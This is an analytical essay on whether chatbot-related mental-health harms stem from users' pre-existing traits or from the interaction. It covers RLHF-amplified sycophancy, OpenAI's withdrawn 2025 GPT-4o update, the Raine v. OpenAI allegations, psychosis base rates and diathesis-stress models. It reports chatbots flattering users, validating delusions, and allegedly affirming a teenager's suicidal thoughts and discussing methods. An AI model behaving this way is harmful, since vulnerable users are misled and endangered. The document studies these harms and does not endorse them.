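# Whether AI harm is a property of the user or arises from the interaction

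## The question and the terms it needs

Chatbots and recommendation feeds are among the most widely used products in the world, and most people who use them come to no serious harm, but a few do. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a ChatGPT user who, over a 300-hour conversation, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. Other cases have ended in death, and some have led to lawsuits, including one that the parents of the teenager Adam Raine brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about why these users came to harm when so many others did not. Some look for the cause in the user, who may have been unwell before the first message. Others look for it in what the product did, or in the interaction between the two.

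ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of people may be lower, because OpenAI's method can count someone with two accounts twice, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% write explicitly of suicidal plans or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If those shares still held at 1.2 billion users, the first group would include about 840,000 people and the other two 1.8 million each, with some overlap.

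None of these figures measures how many people chatbots have harmed. The 0.07% would include a man whose manic episode began before he opened ChatGPT, but miss a woman whose delusion grew out of her conversations if she had stopped writing about it. OpenAI acknowledges that rare conditions are also hard to detect. At a true rate of 0.07%, a detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand would flag more healthy users than ill ones. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), which covers 119 articles, warns that individual case reports and untested lawsuits do not represent users in general or establish a cause.

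This section considers reinforced delusions, self-harm, emotional dependence and a drift toward extreme views. Diel and colleagues cover the first three for chatbots; researchers have studied the fourth mostly in recommendation feeds. Data leaks and fraud by third parties are also real risks of these products, but they fall outside the question because there is little doubt about whether the harm came from the user. A leak exposes everyone in the database, whatever their state of mind, and the fraudster is to blame for a fraud.

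### How the products work

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model on example answers to questions. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they like better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted scores. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a chatbot that agrees with the user will score well whether or not the user is right. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests.

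Training can amplify even a mild bias among raters. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed an idealized case. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer receives a reward half a point higher than every correction. With β at 2, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the model now agrees 54% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would end up below 3%, so biased ratings do the most damage when the model already gave both answers fairly often.

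OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The small group who tried it before launch had liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started, and judged that the clicks had probably amplified this behavior.

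Approval is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models. After training on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Raters' preference for agreement is also modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded three sets of human ratings and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, by 10.6 percentage points in one set and 1.5 in another. This preference was often largest where the user was right.

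Studies may conflict partly because they lump together two behaviors, leaning toward a claim in the prompt and dropping a correct answer because the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Every model showed the first behavior after the first stage of training alone. The second was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every version that had gone through later training. The second behavior probably matters more in a long conversation, since a user with a fixed idea will object more than once. These experiments on training stages used open models, and none of them reproduces what OpenAI did when it used its own users' reactions to train GPT-4o.

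Training fixes the model's general habits, and the conversation then shapes what a particular user gets. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains in its primer on chatbots that each time the user writes, the model receives the whole conversation so far along with the new message. An idea the user suggested in the second message is still part of the input at the two-hundredth, along with the chatbot's reply to it. Many products add a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) divides the work of such a memory into three steps: the system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the same user returns, and inserts them into the new conversation.

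Both features can change how readily a chatbot agrees. Jain and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then asked five models for personal advice with and without the accumulated material. Another model judged whether the advice acknowledged any wrongdoing by the person asking. With a memory profile of the user, overly agreeable answers rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test on 14 models and found a smaller effect. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, whereas long neutral text lowered it slightly. The increase therefore seems to come from information about the person rather than from length alone. The effect varies a good deal between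 models, and none of the students was in a 300-hour conversation. Still, two people who open the same app may get rather different chatbots, so the phrase "the same product" should be used with some care.

A recommender system is software that selects, from a stock of items too large for anyone to browse, the few that a given user sees next, such as the suggested videos on YouTube or the feed on TikTok. A typical system first cuts millions of items down to some hundreds that resemble what the user, or people with similar histories, chose before. It then predicts how likely the user is to click on each item, watch it to the end, comment on it or share it, combines these predictions using weights set by the company, and puts the items with the highest totals at the top. The system records what the user does next and uses it in the next round of predictions. Approval matters in this design too,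 although the user mostly gives it by watching. Findings about feeds apply only partly to chatbots, because a conventional recommender passes on what somebody has already made, while a chatbot writes new text to fit the person using it.

### Traits, states and two meanings of "interaction"

A trait is a stable characteristic of a person, such as lifelong suspiciousness or an inherited liability to psychosis. A state is a temporary condition, such as a week without sleep or the first month after a bereavement. Susceptibility is how likely a given exposure is to harm a person, and it can come from a trait or a state. A trait is present before the person first uses the product, and a careful medical history might reveal it. A state may have begun recently for unrelated reasons, or the product may have brought it on, as when nightly conversations keep the user from sleeping. Susceptibility also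 depends on the exposure, so someone who shrugs off flattery may be easily harmed by a stream of videos about dieting.

"Interaction" causes more confusion, because it has two meanings. In everyday use it means an exchange, the back-and-forth between a user and a system over time. In statistics it means a joint effect, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Either can be present without the other. Take people with and without a history of mania, and some invented figures for how many in every thousand have a breakdown within a year:

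| | No history of mania | History of mania |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 1 | 5 |
| One fixed video | 1 | 9 |
| Nightly chats for months | 3 | 7 |

The video is the same for everyone and does not respond to the viewer, so there is no exchange. Yet it adds four cases per thousand in one group and none in the other, which is a joint effect. The nightly chats are an exchange, and they add two cases per thousand in both groups, so there is no joint effect. (A statistician who compared ratios would object that the chats triple the risk in one group and raise it by 40% in the other. Differences are the better guide when the question is how many people a product harms.)

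Writers on chatbots often move between the two meanings. Dohnány and colleagues locate the risk in the interaction between user and chatbot. They claim both that user and chatbot reinforce each other as the conversation goes on and that the combination creates risks neither would create alone. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Researchers can see an exchange going wrong in a transcript, but to show a joint effect they have to compare different kinds of users under different exposures.

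### Two questions and three views

The questions "Why did this person come to harm?" and "Why do some users come to harm and others not?" sound similar, and people often answer one when asked the other. The first is about what would have had to be different for that person to stay well. The second is about what distinguishes the users in a population who came to harm from those who did not.

Suppose that every user got exactly the same chatbot. A researcher who compared harmed and unharmed users would find differences between them, perhaps in diagnosis, age or loneliness, but none in the chatbot. Those differences could fully explain why some users were harmed and others were not, but they would leave open whether the chatbot contributed to any one person's harm, since every harmed user might have stayed well without it. Conversely, a transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user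 may go a long way toward explaining that user's death without explaining why other users who received similar replies are alive.

Three views compete to explain the harm.

The trait view is that AI harm comes from a stable susceptibility some users bring with them. On this view, the harm surfaced through the product, but something else might have brought it out just as well.

The joint-cause view is that harm requires both a susceptible person and a system that acts on that susceptibility.

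According to the produced-vulnerability view, using an AI system can make a person susceptible to harm, or more susceptible than before, for instance through a feedback loop between user and system. Someone who starts out in ordinary health may be at serious risk after a thousand messages.

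## The view that harm comes from who the user is

The best-known statement of the trait view is OpenAI's defense in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents sued that August, and OpenAI filed its answer on November 25. Many other suits have followed, and OpenAI says a court has coordinated a number of them into a single California proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general brought broader complaints in October 2026.

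### The two accounts in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in its answer that a full reading of Raine's chats shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT." According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company relied on Raine's own messages, in which he told the chatbot that "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT" he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. OpenAI added that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Carrier Management (2025) reported from the same filing that in his last weeks Raine also wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.

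OpenAI also attributed Raine's death to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025). The company argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures. PolitiFact notes that the terms of service also prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

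Only the part of OpenAI's defense about risk factors states the trait view. Misuse is about conduct, and a healthy person can also break the terms of service. The 100 directions to seek help concern what the product did. OpenAI also allowed for more than one cause. In a longer quotation that Futurism printed, the company wrote that misuse had "caused or contributed to" the harm, "in whole or in part." Defense lawyers routinely plead alternatives, so this wording is not an admission, but it means that OpenAI could win even if the trait view were only partly true.

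Raine's parents give a different account in the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC. In September 2024 their son asked ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry, and later about medical school and California's driving rules. By late fall he was writing that life was meaningless and that he felt nothing, although his dog and his grandmother had recently died. The parents allege that the chatbot affirmed his darkest thoughts, drew him away from his family, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a note. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices," and cite ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and availability at any hour.

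Adam Raine's parents also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules twice. In May 2024 it replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

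These accounts are easier to reconcile than the lawyers' tone suggests. A teenager could have had suicidal thoughts for years and not mentioned them to a homework helper for the first two months. Such a history would help explain why Raine died when other students with the same app did not, but it would not settle whether he would have lived if the chatbot had answered him differently. The two deaths in the fall add a further complication, because grief is a passing state, and his came from neither a stable trait nor the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) does not separate these two kinds of user-side cause when it refers to "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances."

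The 100 directions are hard to judge without knowing how often the chatbot should have given one. The family alleges in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. If each of the roughly 100 directions answered a different flagged message, about a quarter of those messages received one, and the chatbot's replies to the rest matter at least as much.

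### Rare cases and the people who treat them

A month before its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI made a more general version of the argument. Emotional distress is "universally present in human societies," it wrote, so as ChatGPT gains users, some conversations will inevitably involve it. It called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare." On this account, illness appears in ChatGPT conversations largely because some of the people using it are ill.

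Some clinicians hold a related position, that chatbots reinforce psychosis but do not cause it. A reinforced delusion could last longer, become harder to treat or lead to an arrest, and the original illness might not have caused these harms on its own. The clinicians' position therefore traces the onset of the illness to the patient but still attributes part of the harm to the chatbot.

OpenAI's results are also hard to reconcile with a strict trait view. On a test of more than 1,000 mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI designed the test to be difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Still, the two versions gave very different replies to the same kinds of simulated distress. A susceptible person using the app in August 2025 would have been talking to a different version from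 one using it in late October. OpenAI did not report whether fewer people came to harm after the change, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

A stronger argument for the trait view is that many people develop psychosis every year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and when a large part of humanity uses chatbots, many of those people will be users.

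Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, gathered 177 studies of how often adults aged 18 to 64 have a first episode of psychosis. The pooled rate was 26.6 per 100,000 person-years, or about 27 first episodes a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, about 320,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would have a first episode in the next year, or about 6,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect.

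The estimate is rough. The statistical uncertainty in the pooled rate gives a range of 264,000 to 380,000, but the true range is wider because rates differed greatly from place to place, 79% of the studies came from Europe, and ChatGPT has many users under 18 and over 64. Studies based on population registers also found higher rates of some diagnoses than studies that counted people arriving at a clinic. Even half the estimate, though, would be a very large number of coincidences.

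Most of those people would not be heavy users, and news reports tend to be about heavy users. Suppose that 1% of users, 12 million people, talk to ChatGPT for hours every day. About 3,200 of them would have a first psychotic episode within a year by chance alone. That would give reporters many cases to write about, each with a long transcript, a frightened family and no earlier diagnosis. Many of the transcripts might well contain delusions about the chatbot, since people who are becoming psychotic often build delusions from whatever is around them.

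Case reports alone therefore prove little about whether chatbots raise the rate of psychosis, and the same arithmetic makes it hard to rule out that they do. If heavy use doubled the risk, those 12 million people would have another 3,200 episodes a year. That would be a serious harm, but it would raise the total among all users by only 1%, far less than the uncertainty in the rate that Jongsma and colleagues calculated. The increase wouldn't be noticeable in national statistics, so to find it, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots less. The base rate also doesn't show whether a person who was already falling ill would have recovered sooner if the chatbot had disagreed.

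OpenAI's figure of 0.07%, or about 840,000 people a week, is much larger than the 6,000 new cases a week, but it also includes people who have been ill for decades. If signs of a first episode lasted three months on average, about 80,000 users would be showing them at any time. The other 760,000 could be people with long-standing illness, people with mania but no psychosis, people whom chatbots had made ill, or people flagged by mistake.

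### People who are becoming ill may use chatbots more

Self-selection can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous when heavy users are compared with light users, because mental illness can itself increase use. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep three hours a night and turn to a chatbot, which is available at any hour, with ideas that friends are tired of hearing about. Someone sinking into depression may withdraw from other people and type to a chatbot instead.

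Illness driving use can have a very large effect on the comparison between heavy users and everyone else. Consider an invented example with the same 12 million heavy users and 320,000 first episodes, in which chatbots have no effect on anyone's health. In this example, 10% of people about to have a first episode become heavy users in the weeks before it, compared with 1% of users in general. Heavy users would then have about 32,000 of the episodes, a rate of 266 per 100,000, while everyone else would have a rate of 24. A researcher comparing the two groups would find that heavy users were eleven times as likely to become psychotic, entirely because the illness drove the use.

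Raine's parents connect the rise in his chats with the rule change of February 2025. A defender of the trait view would say that his condition was getting worse and that he wrote more because of it. One person's chat history can't show which explanation is right, but data from many users could, because OpenAI changed the rule for everyone on the same day, whatever state they were in. A sudden jump in self-harm messages across all users would be hard to explain by thousands of people independently getting worse that week.

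Self-selection weakens the evidence that chatbots cause harm, but it does not show that the harm comes from who the user is. For example, a person who turns to a chatbot because of insomnia may still be worse off after talking to it all night.

### A drug reaction that a gene test can prevent

The trait view has had a clear success in medicine. Between 5% and 8% of patients who took the HIV drug abacavir used to develop a hypersensitivity reaction within six weeks, with symptoms such as fever, rash and vomiting. Those who stopped the drug and later took it again could die. Everyone took the same tablets, whether or not they reacted. In 2002 two research groups independently found that the patients who reacted often carried HLA-B\*57:01, a variant of an immune-system gene.

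Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, tested whether screening patients for the variant could prevent the hypersensitivity reaction. They enrolled 1,956 patients in 19 countries, of whom 5.6% carried the variant, and randomly divided them into two groups. In one group, the researchers tested everyone's blood beforehand and kept carriers off the drug. In the other, patients took abacavir as usual and the researchers tested their stored blood afterward. Neither patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

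The reaction was hard to diagnose because fever and rash have many causes. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had diagnosed it in 2% to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir. Mallal and colleagues therefore followed up each diagnosis with a patch test, putting the drug on the patient's skin and looking for an immune response. The test confirmed a reaction in 23 of 842 unscreened patients (2.7%) and in none of the 802 screened patients. With screening, the rate of diagnosis before patch testing fell only from 7.8% to 3.4%, presumably because the remaining cases were other illnesses or reactions to other drugs.

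In this trial, all 23 patients with a confirmed reaction carried the variant, and none of the 794 patients without it had a reaction. Just under half of the 49 carriers who took abacavir had a confirmed reaction, and 19 tolerated the drug with no sign of one. Mallal and colleagues concluded that the variant is necessary for the reaction but not sufficient. They estimated that screening 100 patients would prevent about four diagnoses of the reaction and deny the drug to two people who could have taken it safely.

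Later work explained part of the mechanism. According to *Parsing interindividual drug variability*, abacavir binds to the protein that the gene variant encodes and changes its shape. Such successes are uncommon. In 2020, *Diagnostic Test Criteria for HLA Genotyping to Prevent Drug Hypersensitivity Reactions* described abacavir as the only drug whose label required this kind of test before treatment.

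Studies of other populations again showed the need for a patch test. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies* describes a study in which the gene variant predicted reactions poorly among 78 Black patients. Yet in a study that confirmed reactions by patch test, every Black and white American patient with a confirmed reaction carried the variant. Mallal and colleagues offer a likely explanation. Where the variant is rare, true reactions are rare too, so a larger share of diagnoses are mistaken, and the genetic test appears to miss reactions when the patients were actually misdiagnosed. Research on chatbots has no equivalent way to confirm whether a chatbot contributed to a user's breakdown. A study of who is susceptible will therefore mix breakdowns that the chatbot contributed to with breakdowns that would have happened anyway.

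Even the abacavir reaction doesn't fit a pure trait view, because it requires both the gene and the drug. The trait explains which patients react, and doctors can act on it without changing the drug. The trait view is probably most useful in this form, which accepts that the system may be part of the cause but holds that the easiest way to prevent harm is to find the few people who should not use it.

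### Whether a company could screen chatbot users

Screening would have to detect a condition much rarer than a reaction to abacavir. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 90% of the people who have such signs and 1% of those who don't. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 with signs and about 9,990 of the 999,300 without them. Only about 6% of the roughly 10,600 people flagged would have signs.

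The table sets this beside the abacavir test, using the confirmed reactions in the unscreened group of the trial, and beside a better detector.

| Per million people tested | Abacavir gene test | Detector with 99% specificity | Detector with 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 27,300 | 700 | 700 |
| Correct alarms | 27,300 | 630 | 630 |
| False alarms | 29,700 | 9,990 | 1,000 |
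| Share of alarms that are right | 48% | 6% | 39% |

The gene test had a specificity of 96.9%, lower than either detector's. Nearly half its positive results were still correct, because the reaction was about 39 times as common among those patients as signs of psychosis or mania are among ChatGPT users. Across 1.2 billion users, the weaker detector would raise about 12.7 million alarms a week, 12 million of them false, and would still miss 84,000 people.

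A real detector's specificity may exceed 99%. If 0.07% is the share of users that OpenAI's system flagged, then it can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.07% of users, which would put its specificity at 99.93% or higher. OpenAI wrote that it accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, but it did not report how many of its flags were correct. Checking the flags would also be hard. Clinicians judging whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed user was acceptable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and deciding from text alone whether a stranger is psychotic is hardly easier.

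How much the false alarms matter depends on what follows them. A patient wrongly kept off abacavir can usually take another HIV drug. OpenAI has used detection to send sensitive conversations to safer models, and has expanded access to crisis hotlines. A healthy user who gets a hotline number by mistake may be annoyed but loses little. Locking 12 million healthy people out of their accounts every week would be much worse. The gentler the response, the less reason there is to reserve it for people a detector flags, and a safer way of answering could go to everyone.

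Doctors also run the gene test before the patient takes the first tablet, and it looks for a trait the patient has had since birth. A detector that reads messages can only work once the conversation is under way, and it finds a state that might have begun years earlier or the night before. It may be useful for stopping a conversation that is going badly, but it doesn't identify people who were susceptible before they started, as screening on the trait view would require. For that, a company would need medical records or honest answers to a questionnaire, and people in the early stages of psychosis often don't believe that anything is wrong with them.

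### Whether "vulnerable" means more than "harmed"

Suppose a man with no psychiatric history develops delusions after three months of conversation with a chatbot. A defender of the trait view can reply that he must have had a hidden susceptibility, since millions of others had similar conversations and stayed well. But the only evidence for the susceptibility is the breakdown it is supposed to explain. If "vulnerable" means no more than "was harmed," no case could count against the trait view. Research on accident proneness, the idea that some workers have more accidents because of who they are, ran into the same problem.

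Researchers can avoid this problem by recording susceptibility first and seeing later who comes to harm. The abacavir trial did this with blood samples taken before anyone received the drug. No test for psychosis is as precise, but clinicians can identify groups at higher risk. *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?* pooled four studies that followed 1,051 people with early signs of other mental disorders, such as depression or bipolar disorder. They developed psychosis at a rate of 12.9 per 1,000 person-years, almost fifty times the general rate that Jongsma and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the studies were small and the plausible range ran from 4.3 to 38.6, but even the low end is about sixteen times the general rate.

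So susceptibility to psychosis can be defined before any harm occurs, but it predicts poorly which individuals will have an episode. At a rate of 12.9 per 1,000, nearly 99% of these people would have no psychotic episode in the following year. The trait view could therefore be right about which groups are at risk and still be of little use in deciding who may open an account.

In Raine's case, the evidence of earlier risk is weaker than OpenAI's wording suggests. The history the company cites comes from messages he wrote while using ChatGPT, which his parents blame for his decline. This history may well be accurate, since many teenagers hide suicidal thoughts for years, but people in despair also tend to remember their past as darker than it was. A record from before September 2024, such as a doctor's note or a diary, would be far better evidence. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts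 under seal and wrote in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts may show when he first mentioned his earlier history and what the chatbot had already written to him by then.

His age, at least, was a fact before the first message, but it is a crude measure of susceptibility. Millions of teenagers use ChatGPT, and being 16 does little to distinguish those who will come to serious harm from their classmates.

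For adults, medical records from before ChatGPT came out in 2022 would show which diagnoses preceded its use. Researchers could match each user who had a breakdown with similar users who did not, and count the earlier diagnoses in both groups. Roughly equal numbers would be strong evidence against the trait view. If the harmed users had many more, that would show that susceptibility came first, but the records would look the same if a chatbot harmed only susceptible people.

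## The view that harm needs both a predisposition and a trigger

Long before chatbots existed, psychiatry had the diathesis-stress model, also called the stress-vulnerability model. It attributes a disorder to the combination of a predisposition that may never show (the diathesis) and an event or exposure that triggers it (the stressor). Several psychiatrists have now applied the model to chatbots.

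### How the model developed

In *Schizotaxia, Schizotypy, Schizophrenia*, Meehl (1962) proposed that an inherited defect in the nervous system was "necessary, but not sufficient" for schizophrenia. He argued that, without knowing anything about people's behavior, you could have better than even odds of picking someone whom psychiatrists would diagnose with schizophrenia only if you picked someone whose identical twin had the illness. Everyone with the defect would grow up with certain traits, such as mildly disordered thinking and a fear of other people, but most would never fall ill. Those who did would also have had other misfortunes, such as an anxious constitution or a damaging upbringing. Even the worst upbringing would not lead to schizophrenia in someone without the defect.

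Meehl illustrated this with an imaginary society in which everything depends on distinguishing fine shades of color. Some colorblind people there would break down, and their therapists would learn a lot about their shame and their strict mothers. The therapists could be right about every patient and still miss the gene on the X chromosome that set the patients apart from other people with strict mothers. Chatbot transcripts can likewise miss what sets harmed users apart from others who had similar conversations.

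Meehl thought the most important trigger was probably the "schizophrenogenic mother," whose mixed feelings toward her child pushed the child into illness. His patients' accounts of their mothers largely fitted this picture, but psychiatrists have since abandoned the theory, which is also a reason for caution about naming a trigger. Geneticists now attribute the inherited risk to many genes. Meehl himself had seen part of the difficulty, which was that many of these mothers probably carried the defect. They could pass on both the predisposition and a difficult home, and the two would be hard to separate in a study of families.

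In *Vulnerability: A New View of Schizophrenia* (1977), Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring treated vulnerability as a matter of degree, so that the more vulnerable a person is, the less stress it takes to bring on an episode. In their account, the episodes are temporary even though the vulnerability lasts, but several episodes in quick succession can look like one permanent illness. Scott Monroe and Anne Simons examined the model's use for depression in *Diathesis-Stress Theories in the Context of Life Stress Research* (1991) and argued that researchers had to think as carefully about stress as about the predisposition, partly because a predisposition can affect which stressors people meet.

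The model is attractive because stress alone explains little. Quaedflieg and Smeets (2012) point out in *Stress Vulnerability Models* that only a minority of people who go through very stressful events become ill.

### A sum or a product

Researchers can combine the two factors in different ways. Let *d* be the strength of a person's predisposition, *s* the strength of the stressor and *T* the threshold for harm. In the sum form, the person comes to harm when *d* + *s* reaches *T*. In the product form, *d* × *s* must reach *T*, so there is no harm if either factor is zero.

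Ana and Ben are invented users. Ana has no predisposition (*d* = 0), and Ben has a strong one (*d* = 7). Each could use a careful chatbot that questions strange claims (*s* = 1) or a flattering one that agrees with them all night (*s* = 9). The threshold is 8.

| | Sum form | Product form |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, careful chatbot | 1, unharmed | 0, unharmed |
| Ana, flattering chatbot | 9, harmed | 0, unharmed |
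| Ben, careful chatbot | 8, harmed | 7, unharmed |
| Ben, flattering chatbot | 16, harmed | 63, harmed |

Replacing the flattering chatbot with the careful one would protect Ana but not Ben under the sum form. Under the product form, it would protect Ben, and Ana was never in danger. The numbers are arbitrary, and different ones would change some of the cells. But no chatbot can harm Ana under the product form, whereas a strong enough exposure can harm anyone under the sum form.

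Quaedflieg and Smeets describe four versions of the model. In the strictest, even severe stress has no effect on a person without the predisposition, which was also Meehl's position. In the loosest, everyone has a place on a scale from vulnerable to resilient, and extreme stress can make even very resilient people ill. Only the strictest version fits the joint-cause view exactly. The looser ones allow for people like Ben in the sum column, who would have broken down with almost any chatbot, and for people like Ana, whom the exposure harmed by itself.

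Moderate cases can't show which form is right. If Ben's predisposition and the flattering chatbot each had a strength of 5, both forms would predict that Ben breaks down with the flattering chatbot and that nobody else comes to harm. The informative cases are people with no predisposition and very heavy exposure. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible one, apparently the same man whose 300-hour conversation convinced him that he had discovered a new formula. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis and had opened ChatGPT to help with his son's assignment. Within three weeks he was paranoid and no longer sleeping or eating properly. His case would count against the product form if his predisposition was zero, but the lack of a diagnosis doesn't establish that, and nobody measured his susceptibility beforehand.

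### Refinements that change the answer

Ben looks like someone who should stay away from chatbots. Jay Belsky and Michael Pluess gave a reason to doubt this kind of conclusion in *Beyond Diathesis Stress* (2009). Their differential-susceptibility hypothesis is that some people are more sensitive to their surroundings in general, so the people a bad environment harms most also gain most from a good one. Earlier studies could easily have mistaken these sensitive people for merely vulnerable ones because, as *Therapygenetics* (2013) explains, very few had measured good environments or good outcomes.

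Suppose the flattering chatbot lowers Ben's well-being by five points. If he is merely vulnerable, the careful chatbot might raise it by one point, as it would for anybody else. If he is sensitive in Belsky and Pluess's sense, it might raise it by five, and a company that locked him out would deny the product to one of the people it could help most. No one has yet shown this pattern among chatbot users. To find it, researchers would have to give susceptible people a well-designed chatbot as well as observe them with a bad one.

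Another complication is that people help to create their own stressors. Constance Hammen called this stress generation in *Generation of Stress in the Course of Unipolar Depression* (1991). Her model separates dependent events, which result at least partly from what a person does, from independent ones, such as a relative's illness. *Causes and consequences of stress generation* (2022) summarizes earlier research in which people with depression had more dependent events than other people, especially conflicts with others, but not more independent ones. Dependent events also predict a later increase in their symptoms.

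Almost everything a chatbot writes is a dependent event in this sense. A user who asks whether the neighbors are watching will get a reply about the neighbors. The user also decides how long to talk and whether to do it at three in the morning. In Ana and Ben's table, the stressor was a property of the chatbot, but in a real conversation Ben's predisposition would help determine the stressor's strength, so two people could have very different exposures to the same chatbot.

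The closest thing to an independent event is a change the company makes for all users, such as the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Even this is only partly independent, because people who were writing to ChatGPT more at the time were more exposed to it. *Non-random patterns in the co-occurrence and accumulation of adverse life events* (2026) warns that independent and dependent events are hard to separate in ordinary life too. For example, a checklist may count a road accident as independent even when the person was driving recklessly.

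Sensitization, finally, means that each episode lowers the threshold for the next. Under the product form, Ben scored 7 with the careful chatbot and was safe because his threshold was 8. If a breakdown lowered his threshold to 6, the same chatbot would no longer be safe for him. And if the flattering chatbot had brought on that breakdown, it would have helped to create his later vulnerability.

*The Role of Emotion in Psychosis Onset and Symptom Persistence* (2025) summarizes a study by Inez Myin-Germeys and colleagues that provides some evidence for heightened reactivity. For six days, 42 patients whose psychosis was in remission, 47 close relatives of patients and 49 healthy people reported their stress and any psychotic experiences, however slight. Patients had more intense psychotic experiences when an activity or event was stressful. Relatives had more intense experiences during stressful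 activities but not after stressful events, and the healthy group showed no link between stress and psychotic experiences.

This is the kind of joint effect the diathesis-stress model predicts. It is weaker evidence that episodes lower the threshold, because six days are too short to show a change and the patients may have been more reactive before they became ill. A suspicious mood could also make an ordinary activity feel stressful. Stress does not always make people more fragile. Quaedflieg and Smeets note that manageable stress in childhood can make a person less reactive later.

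### The model applied to chatbots

Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat the chatbot as a new kind of stressor. It is available all night, so emotional conversations can cut into sleep and keep the user agitated. A lonely user may come to rely on it and hear less from people who would question an odd idea. It also tends to agree with the user, whereas a therapist using cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis tests a belief together with the patient without endorsing it.

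Only the lost sleep resembles a stressor in the usual sense. Flattery is pleasant, and few people would call it a strain. Isolation and constant validation seem to do harm by removing a protection, the friend or relative who would have expressed some doubt. Quaedflieg and Smeets count protective factors as a separate part of the model. A flattering chatbot might do far more harm to someone who has stopped answering the phone than to someone whose sister calls every evening.

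The links furthest from the chatbot have the most support. *Stressful life events and their association with symptom severity and functioning* (2026) cites a systematic review that linked stressful life events to a higher risk of relapse among people who already have a psychotic disorder. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (2026) describes theories in which hardship or poor sleep produces strange and unpleasant experiences, and the delusion is the person's attempt to explain them. If these theories are right, a chatbot could do harm just by offering a bad explanation when the person is trying to make sense of those experiences.

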